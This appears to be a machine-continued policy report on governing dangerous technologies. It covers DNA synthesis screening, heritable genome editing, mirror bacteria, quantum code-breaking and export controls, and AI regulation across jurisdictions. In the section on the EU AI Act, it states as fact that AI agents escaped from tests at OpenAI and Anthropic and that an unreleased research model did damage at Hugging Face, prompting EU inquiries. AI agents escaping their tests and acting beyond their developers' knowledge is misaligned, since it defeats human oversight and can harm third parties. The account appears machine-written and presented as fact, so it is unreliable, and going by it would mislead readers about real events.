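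President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, and a new policy on high-risk biology followed in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, on the policy's principles. He says some research is too risky to pursue, including "dangerous gain-of-function research" and work abroad without proper oversight. He also says that everyone in biomedical research must assess risks, and that institutions and funders will be held accountable for failures to report them. The word "dangerous" is hard to apply because researchers don't always know beforehand what a change will do. For example, a reviewer who judged the Australian mousepox experiment by its aim might well have approved it.

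DNA synthesis screening is meant to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. Software compares each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private organisations wrote screening software for companies to use voluntarily. The US government tied screening to research funding in 2024 (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but a May 2025 order directed agencies to revise or replace that framework.

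The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science money may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy as a clear improvement. A federal agency will test the screening software rather than rely on suppliers' claims, and benchtop machines must block jobs that approved software has not cleared. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

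Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that screen. This helps explain why companies have asked for regulation. In June 2026 the heads of several DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they were concerned that AI makes biological weapons easier to create. Both houses of Congress have bills on the subject, but neither has become law.

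A national law could affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that if suppliers must screen to sell to Americans, foreign companies will adopt screening without any treaty. Such a law would not reach suppliers that don't sell to Americans.

### Heritable genome editing

In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls, and a third edited child was born later. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already safely prevent fathers from passing it to their children, so the girls were exposed to the risks of editing for little medical benefit. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural variant that protects some people from the virus.

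He ignored a norm that scientists had stated publicly. An international summit concluded in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for reproduction before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the practice since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans, but none stopped him. In December 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

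National rules on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo are now fairly consistent, at least as written. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries whose policies they examined prohibited it, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. The United States blocks it through a clause in the annual budget, which Congress has to keep renewing, that stops the FDA from considering applications. Researchers can't use federal money to study embryo editing, but in most states they can use private money.

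In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. This would be a pause in the terms used here, because it has a fixed length. The three bodies represent people who edit patients' cells, making changes that the patients' children do not inherit. They have commercial as well as ethical reasons to keep a scandal over edited babies from damaging their field.

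A year later a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage. The team used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, to find out whether it avoids the damage that earlier CRISPR experiments had done to embryos (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Their paper had not yet passed peer review, and they did not start any pregnancies. Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells genetic screening of IVF embryos, supported the work.

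Alexis Komor, who helped to develop base editing, called the study a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements" and said it may have broken a gentleman's agreement. Egli's team did nothing that the 75 countries' rules on pregnancy were meant to prevent. But if base editing proves safe, scientists will lose the objection they most easily agree on, which is the danger to the child. People who oppose enhancement for other reasons will then need laws that don't depend on that danger.

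### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules, and nobody is close to making one.

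In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the scientists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards making mirror cells themselves. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, because many defences depend on the shape of the invader's molecules. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article.

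The scientists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They proposed what amounts to a moratorium, asking researchers not to create such a bacterium, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They wanted work on mirror-image drugs to continue. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium in 2025, but no treaty mentions mirror life, and compliance by scientists and funders is voluntary.

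Critics think the call came too early. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared it to banning the transistor out of worry about cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has stressed that a living mirror cell is still far off and that the molecules could be useful. These objections are stronger arguments against broad limits on mirror chemistry than against a ban on mirror organisms, since laboratories can make the useful molecules without creating an organism. It is difficult to draw a line between the two because some steps would make mirror-image drugs cheaper and also bring a living mirror cell closer. Scientists have not agreed on which of those steps to give up.

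The evidence for the danger is also theoretical, and nobody can fully test it without making the thing they fear. That may be a good reason for caution, but it means the moratorium has no obvious way to end.

### Does it help to stop early?

| Call for restraint | What existed at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | First experiments, no products | Everyone waited, then worked under graded rules |
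| Bird flu, 2012 | Two completed studies | A year's halt, then a dispute that continues |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | A cheap tool in thousands of laboratories | Edited babies within three years |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Some of the molecules, no organism | No known attempt |

Scientists observed research halts most fully when nobody yet had a product to sell or a patient waiting. But acting that early has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is easy to control, people don't know enough about its effects to control it well, and by the time they do, too many interests depend on it. The Asilomar conference addressed this with provisional rules that the NIH could loosen. This works when early mistakes are small and researchers can learn from them, but it is less useful for mirror life, where the first mistake could be permanent.

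Four cases are too few to prove that timing was decisive. The mirror-life moratorium has lasted two years, but nobody could have built the organism in that time anyway, so it has hardly been tested. Timing also wasn't the only difference between heritable editing and gene splicing. By 2018 one ambitious person with a small team could do heritable editing, whereas in 1974 Berg's group knew most of the people they had to persuade.

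Self-restraint by scientists also cannot restrain a government that works in secret. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was recruiting biologists to use the new genetics in weapons. The Soviet government had also signed a treaty against such weapons, and broke it. The treaty had no means of checking compliance, so it was no more effective than the scientists' professional norm.

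### Biological controls as a model for AI

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* (2023) that biology is a better model for AI than nuclear technology is. In her account, the public first encountered nuclear technology as a bomb and then through accidents, and the resulting fear ruined the prospects of a safe source of energy. Biotechnology, by contrast, developed under prohibitions, regulations and professional ethics, and still produced mRNA vaccines in record time. She credits the Biological Weapons Convention with pausing an arms race, which gave scientists and regulators time to set standards, and she wanted a six-month pause in AI to do the same.

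The Soviet Union, one of the two superpowers, sped up its weapons work after signing, which contradicts her history. Her comparison is more convincing on everyday regulation. Like biology, AI has countless legitimate uses, so a rule that separates peaceful from hostile purposes suits it better than one that restricts a material. Developers have also borrowed graded precautions from biology. In 2023 Anthropic introduced "AI safety levels" modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. But the biological rules were helped by the fact that few governments saw much military value in the weapons they gave up, whereas many see it in AI.

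A narrower proposal would ban only the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei hoped that Trump and Xi would agree to such a ban in September 2026. He thought limiting the speed of AI progress would be much harder because of AI's military value. *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes him, asks how anyone would detect a violation, since this work can be done on isolated computers and needs no visible test.

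Lewis thinks an agreement requires a shared sense of danger, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis produced, and a shared wish to act on it. He sees neither in Beijing or Moscow. He adds that each extra participant makes agreement harder, and that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. Dual-use equipment also makes evidence unreliable. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan after soil samples seemed to connect it with weapons. Lewis describes these as biological weapons, but the American claim was about an ingredient of nerve gas. He would rather ask what should be added to existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

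The Convention already bans the weapons Amodei is worried about, because it covers biological weapons however they are made. A second ban on states would add little unless it came with verification. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* points to a different benefit of talks. It argues that a country denied access to advanced AI may suspect its rival of planning biological weapons, and may develop its own in response even if the suspicion is false. Talks might reduce such suspicion without settling whether anyone is cheating.

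An agreement between the United States and China could do more about private groups, which neither government wants to help. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two countries seek common ground on keeping AI models from helping such groups obtain biological or chemical weapons. It cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. NTI reports that in September 2026 Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse of its models that could support weapons development, and that its safeguards did not stop all of it.

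Part of this kind of agreement would be unusually easy to check, because each government could test the other country's public models by asking them questions, as Kimi's evaluators did. But users can remove the safeguards from a model they can download, and the tests would not cover models that a government keeps for itself.

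## Does quantum computing need arms control?

A country can defend itself against a code-breaking quantum computer by changing its own encryption, so anyone who proposes a treaty on quantum computing has to show what the treaty would add to that defence.

### How the codes would break

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact set up a secret connection. It uses pairs of keys, one public and one private. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, the common size, the product has 617 digits. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor a number that large in a reasonable time.

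In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method for quantum computers that turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Factoring 15, for example, can start with the successive powers of 7. Dividing them by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49, and the numbers on either side are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, which are the prime factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can put a huge range of powers into one combined state, then make the amplitudes interfere so that a measurement gives information about the pattern's length.

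Shor's algorithm also solves the problems behind the other main public-key systems, as Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues explain in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Public-key systems also authenticate software updates and Bitcoin payments, so an attacker with a capable quantum computer could forge signatures as well as read messages. Forging signatures this way has to wait until such a machine exists, but an eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages today and read them once it does.

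### How large a machine would it take?

Today's qubits fail roughly once in every thousand operations, while factoring RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. Engineers therefore plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable *logical* qubit. Published estimates of how many physical qubits are needed to factor RSA-2048 have fallen quickly.

| Date of estimate | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Running time |
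|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting circuits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Superconducting circuits | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| February 2026 | Superconducting circuits with many more connections | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| March 2026 | Single atoms held by lasers | 26,000 | About seven months |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

Craig Gidney of Google made the 2025 estimate and co-wrote the 2019 one. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), the source of the February figure, shows that using more qubits can shorten the computation. With 400,000 qubits, its machine would finish in a day instead of a month. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reports the March estimate. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, put the requirement for the most compact designs at around 10,000 qubits.

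The October estimate, from the French company Alice & Bob and its academic partners, is for a machine built from cat qubits. A cat qubit stores information in an electromagnetic field in a way that makes bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, extremely rare. The machine then mainly has to correct the other kind, so it needs only about 16 physical qubits for each logical one. A run would take 7.84 hours, and an attacker would need 9.6 runs on average.

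This design assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip. Alice & Bob's researchers have reported 44 minutes without one, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need 45,000 qubits if the time were about an hour. The company also has a commercial interest in making cat qubits look promising, and the work has not yet passed peer review.

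The lowest figures generally depend on hardware that nobody has built, so *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares only estimates that make similar hardware assumptions. It describes a flat grid of half a million qubits as a better understood way to break elliptic-curve encryption than a smaller Pinnacle machine, in which each qubit needs ten connections. The table shows a nearly 900-fold fall since 2019, but all except the first twentyfold reduction depends on a large change in the assumed hardware.

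Existing machines are much smaller. Live Science says the best processors have hundreds of qubits, and IBM's Condor chip has 1,121. Caltech engineers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but the array isn't a working computer. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that IBM aims to build a machine with 100,000 qubits by 2033. If IBM succeeds and the 2026 estimates are roughly right, a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 in the 2030s. Neither condition is certain, and the machine would also have to keep its errors under control for days.

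### Encryption that any country can switch on

In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards for replacing the vulnerable encryption. The one for setting up secret connections hides the key in a large set of equations with small random errors. School algebra would be enough to find the key if the errors weren't there, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it with them, even on a quantum computer. The other two standards are for digital signatures. One uses similar mathematics, and the other uses a different kind as a fallback.

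In November 2024 a NIST draft proposed discouraging the use of RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallowing it after 2035. Britain wants organisations to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2031 and the rest by 2035, and the European Union's target for high-risk uses is the end of 2030. Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days* reports that regulators are also pressing banks to replace RSA-2048 by 2035. Governments set these dates before the 2026 estimates appeared, and Pappalardo and colleagues now call for an "immediate migration effort". Major web browsers already use quantum-resistant encryption to connect to websites that support it, but old industrial equipment and satellites will take longer to convert.

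Nobody has proved that the new encryption methods are secure. In 2022 researchers in Belgium took about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor to break SIKE, which NIST was still considering as a standard. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm for problems related to those behind the main NIST standards, but other researchers found a fatal error in it within days. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrid encryption during the transition. It combines an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

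### Is there enough time?

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a test of whether an organisation is replacing its encryption fast enough. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break its current encryption. The organisation has a problem if *x* + *y* > *z*.

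Suppose that data must stay secret for 15 years, migration takes seven, and the machine arrives in ten. A file sent in year seven, just before the migration ends, should stay secret until year 22, but anyone who kept a copy can read it from year ten, so it is exposed for 12 years. A file sent today should stay secret until year 15, so it is exposed for five.

A treaty that delayed the machine by five years would increase *z* and cut the longest exposure from 12 years to seven. A country could achieve the same cut without anyone's consent by completing its migration in two years instead of seven. But delay would also help protect files that an eavesdropper has already copied, which faster migration can't do. With five more years, the file sent today would stop being sensitive just as the machine arrived. However, the treaty would have to hold back every state capable of building the machine,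 including any that worked in secret.

A state that cheated on a quantum treaty would gain little against opponents who had already updated their software to use post-quantum encryption. Nuclear weapons are different because no government can make its cities immune to them, so its safety depends on what other governments do with their weapons.

Countries still partly depend on one another. Both ends of a connection must support the new encryption, and a government that shares secrets with an ally relies on the ally's systems to protect them. Poorer countries may also be late to switch. These are reasons to help other countries replace their encryption, which doesn't require limiting anyone's quantum computers.

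### An "Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI"

In *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (2025), the legal scholar Mauritz Kop proposes controlling the technology itself through a United Nations treaty partly modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would stop designated high-risk quantum capabilities from spreading and guarantee the right to peaceful research. Members would declare relevant activities, accept inspections and, later, limit weapons that use quantum technology, especially autonomous ones.

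An agency modelled on the IAEA would check compliance. It would have a governing board, a technical staff and its own inspectors. The inspectors would examine declarations and monitor sites remotely or, where members agreed, in person. Countries that complied would get easier access to non-sensitive technology. Kop also proposes shared research centres like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

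Kop thinks quantum technologies could upset the strategic balance on a scale perhaps not seen since nuclear weapons. Early rules might discourage an arms race, and inspections might reassure countries enough to cooperate on research instead of splitting into rival blocs. He would try to win China over by offering it a real part in writing the rules, along with access to markets and joint research.

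Kop acknowledges the obstacles to a treaty. It is hard to say which quantum technology counts as a weapon when so much of it consists of algorithms and software. Inspectors would need access to laboratories full of state and trade secrets, and rival powers would have to agree on the terms. Kop also warns that premature regulation, by which he mostly means American security rules, could stifle innovation or lock in poor technical choices before anyone knows what quantum technology can do. This warning applies at least as strongly to his own treaty, because treaties are usually harder to amend than national regulations. He suggests starting with existing international bodies and a non-binding UN declaration.

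The falling estimates show how quickly a treaty's definition could go out of date. If a 2019 treaty had capped quantum computers at one million qubits, a twentieth of the number then thought necessary to break RSA-2048, it would now allow a machine 44 times the size of the October 2026 design. A much lower cap would rule out machines that chemists hope to use. Inspectors would have trouble telling codebreaking from chemistry, and breaking a code needs no visible test. A government that could read its rivals' messages would have good reason to keep that secret, as Britain did after it broke German codes in the Second World War.

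Kop (2026), in *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security*, accepts part of this criticism. He writes that qubits and algorithms are ill-suited to the accounting that the IAEA applies to enriched uranium. He now puts more weight on the United States and its allies denying sensitive technology to adversaries, while restricting trade no more than security requires. He keeps the agency as a longer-term possibility. It would begin by setting technical baselines and coordinating incident reports, and would take on more intrusive verification only if a treaty emerged.

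### Principles, shared access and standards

Kop also discusses a looser accord, "Qubits for Peace", in which states would promise not to use quantum computers to breach the confidentiality of civilian critical infrastructure, and would help poorer countries migrate to quantum-resistant encryption. The promise would be hard to verify because spying is secret. The help is the stronger half of the idea because it would be useful even if some states broke their promise. Kop's proposed "global quantum research zone" would let countries share machines that most of them can't afford to build. That might reduce countries' fear of being excluded, although governments would probably keep their code-breaking work out of a shared laboratory.

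Other proposals rely on narrower groups. Dekker, Lambert and Martin-Bariteau, in *Enabling Quantum Technology Cooperation*, want the G7 countries to adopt common risk-based rules and set up a contact group to align their trade measures. The German Marshall Fund (2026) reports that the United States, Europe and Japan have each made international standards part of their quantum strategies. Common standards would help equipment from different countries work together, but they would not stop a government from building a code-breaking machine. Krelina (2025), in *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, expects quantum tools to spread widely and argues for ethical norms and international cooperation to prepare for that.

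### Export controls without a treaty

Governments have gone furthest with export controls, which resemble the ones on advanced AI chips. The American rule of September 2024 covers complete quantum computers, processors, cooling systems, amplifiers, materials and software. The National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for almost every destination, even Canada and Britain, but that a country can earn an exception by adopting adequate controls of its own. This gives allies a reason to copy the American rule. Companies don't need a licence to employ people from China or Russia on controlled work, but they must report each year on the technology they share with foreign staff.

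In October 2024, the Dutch government announced that exporting eight types of quantum product outside the European Union would require a licence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Netherlands to Control Exports of Quantum Technology Products Starting December*. EU-wide controls took effect on 15 November 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. Governments would normally have agreed on such a list through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates exports of weapons and dual-use goods by consensus. Russia, a member, has obstructed updates since 2022, so other members adopted similar lists separately.

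These rules bind exporters in the countries that adopt them, but the countries they target have made no commitments. The rules don't limit what a laboratory may build at home or what China builds with its own parts.

The thresholds combine the number of qubits with the error rate. A computer with 34 qubits needs a licence only if its two-qubit operations fail no more than about once in 10,000, while one with 2,000 needs a licence whatever its error rate. Even a perfect 34-qubit machine could not threaten any encryption in use. Describing its state takes 2³⁴ amplitudes, or about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, so one large server could simulate it. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* says there is no logical reason to restrict machines so far from being able to break codes. The best defence of the threshold is that a very low error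 rate shows the maker has technology worth scaling up.

Nguyen (2025) argues that governments are responding to stories about what quantum computers might do more than to what the machines have done. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) describes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that finds the timing of quantum export controls unusual. Export controls usually begin with mature products and later extend to the equipment and materials that go into them, but quantum controls arrived before the industry had matured.

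Researchers complain that the controls make collaboration harder. Some experts in The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls* warn that the rules could fragment global research networks. Others want Europe to build coalitions and its own capacity before it adopts rules for the whole bloc. Dekker and colleagues say that a lack of harmonisation among G7 countries hinders innovation, whereas Nguyen calls the national controls virtually identical. Both can be right, because the countries' lists of controlled items are nearly the same but each country issues its own licences. The concern about research is plausible, but the effect of these controls is hard to separate from the general decline in scientific cooperation with China.

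The controls may also be helping China to become self-sufficient. *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, says the controls pushed Chinese laboratories and start-ups to work with domestic suppliers. But it also traces the supply chain to earlier government support and to signs in 2018 that American controls were coming. China would probably have built much of it anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

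Controls on equipment also miss much of the progress in code-breaking. Pappalardo and colleagues attribute this progress to better algorithms and error correction as well as better hardware. Anyone can read the papers on algorithms and error correction, so a laboratory in China can use Gidney's methods as freely as one in California. Export controls could still delay the hardware, which would increase *z* in Mosca's inequality, but only for the countries they target.

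### What would strengthen the case for controls?

Military quantum sensors could justify an agreement more easily than code-breaking could. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because an enemy can't find them, and some analysts think quantum sensors might change that. If they did, no software update could hide the submarines again. A country that feared losing its submarines in a surprise attack might put its other weapons on higher alert. Kop considers improved detection and targeting among the most destabilising uses of quantum technology.

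There is some physical reason to doubt that quantum sensors will make submarines easy to find. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive would detect it from only ten times as far away. The gain would be smaller in practice, because waves and natural changes in the field create noise. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects better battlefield sensing but describes current quantum systems as error-prone and hard to scale up. Broad controls on sensors would also hold back useful work. For example, experts at a workshop SIPRI helped organise recommended exploring quantum technologies as a way to verify agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

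Faster AI could shorten the time available for migration to post-quantum cryptography. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) uses a search driven by language models to find quantum circuits that need fewer operations. A Toffoli is one of the most demanding operations in the calculation, and Gidney's 2025 design needs about 6.5 billion. Fewer operations can mean a shorter running time, but they don't make the qubits more reliable. If AI sped up the hardware too and the machine arrived in five years while migration took seven, attackers would have two years to read current messages and forge signatures. A delay would then be more valuable than it is now, but governments would have less time to negotiate one.

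AI might also help someone find a flaw in the new encryption. Countries could then no longer protect themselves without a treaty, at least until they could switch to another method. But controls on quantum computers would help only if attackers needed one to exploit the flaw, and researchers broke SIKE with an ordinary processor.

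## What happens when countries regulate differently?

Few rules on AI or biotechnology protect a country that acts alone as well as quantum-resistant encryption does. Some apply where people do the work, so a clinic or company can avoid them by moving to another country. Others apply where a company sells its product, so it can't avoid them by moving its laboratory.

### The AI rules of late 2026

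| Jurisdiction | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the largest models also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety plan, a report on each new model, and notice of serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
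| New York (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | A published safety plan and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois (employment law) | Employers that use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal | No discriminatory effects; notice to workers | Damages and civil penalties under the state's human rights law |
| United States (federal) | Nobody, as there is no frontier AI law | Voluntary testing | None |
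| China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Content controls, labels on AI output, and security reviews for services that could sway public opinion | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, as the government has introduced no frontier AI bill | Voluntary testing; general laws still apply | None specific to frontier AI |

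The EU's AI Act has the widest scope and the heaviest fines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act covers companies based outside the EU if they offer a model there. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which brings the extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines since 2 August 2026. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

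The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)).

The AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic are the first serious case for the Commission's new powers. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies must report such incidents but sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She also said her officials had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Bloomberg's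 *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it has requested information.

It may not have the power to punish anyone for these incidents. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But the Act also requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). China's rules on generative AI likewise exempt systems that the public can't use. California's fines are small, but its law is clearer on this point because it requires large developers to regularly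 send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. So a company can't identify the weakest jurisdiction from the size of the fines alone.

### Washington and the states

The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws, but Congress has so far not passed a statute that does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three attempts. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. In March the White House published a framework asking Congress for a single national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that would treat conflicting state laws as invalid. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor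 an agency can cancel a state law.

Congress can override state AI laws, but it has been reluctant to. The Senate once rejected a broad override by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a House bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, independent auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

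Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new Congress does not meet until January, so the state laws remain in force for now, although the federal task force can still challenge them in court.

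### Patients who crossed borders

A *regulatory haven* is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity because its rules are weaker than those elsewhere. Some of the clearest examples come from reproductive medicine. In mitochondrial replacement, a doctor moves the nuclear DNA from a patient's egg into a donor's egg whose own nuclear DNA has been removed. The child inherits the donor's healthy mitochondria, which contain a small amount of her DNA.

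In the United States, a clinic needed the FDA's permission to try mitochondrial replacement, and none had it. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, used the technique to treat a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. His team prepared the eggs in New York but transferred the embryo in Mexico, where, he told *New Scientist*, "there are no rules". A boy was born in April 2016. By then Congress had barred the FDA from considering applications, through the same budget clause that blocks heritable genome editing. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

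A clinic in Kyiv then began using a similar method for infertility and accepted foreign patients. Embryotools, a company in Barcelona, ran a trial with an Athens clinic after Greek authorities approved it, and the first baby was born in 2019. In these cases, a couple, a doctor and a company each moved part of the work to a country that allowed it.

Britain's Parliament instead legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 for women at risk of passing on serious disease, and the regulator approves each case. The licensed clinic, in Newcastle, had reported eight births by 2025, and its doctors follow the children's development. The parents of the boy conceived through the Mexican transfer declined further testing of his mitochondria unless it became medically necessary. A country with looser rules can therefore leave others with less evidence about a procedure as well as less control over it.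 However, a strict country that licenses a procedure gives its own patients less reason to go abroad for it.

Companies interested in embryo editing are also looking for countries with looser rules. Press reports in 2025 said that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with about $30 million in funding, had considered the United Arab Emirates, and that Bootstrap Bio had considered Honduras. Neither company is known to have started a pregnancy.

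Relocation is easy in this field because it takes only a few specialists, an existing IVF clinic and patients willing to fly. Governments also can't block the result as they can block the sale of an unsafe drug made abroad, because they won't refuse entry to a child over how a doctor created the embryo.

### Can AI training move as easily?

Frontier AI training is harder to move to another country than an embryo transfer. A large new data centre usually takes more than a year to build, and American export rules limit where its chips can go. Companies also depend on a small group of researchers, many of whom live around San Francisco. A trained model is much easier to move. One with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in under half an hour.

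A developer can use chips in another country without moving its staff. Chinese AI developers, who can't freely buy the best American chips, have rented time on them in data centres abroad. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November. It later put Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, and six others in the region under trade restrictions. These rentals are the best evidence so far that developers can move training abroad to avoid a rule. They also show the limits of doing so, since the chips still came from American designers and Washington could tighten its controls.

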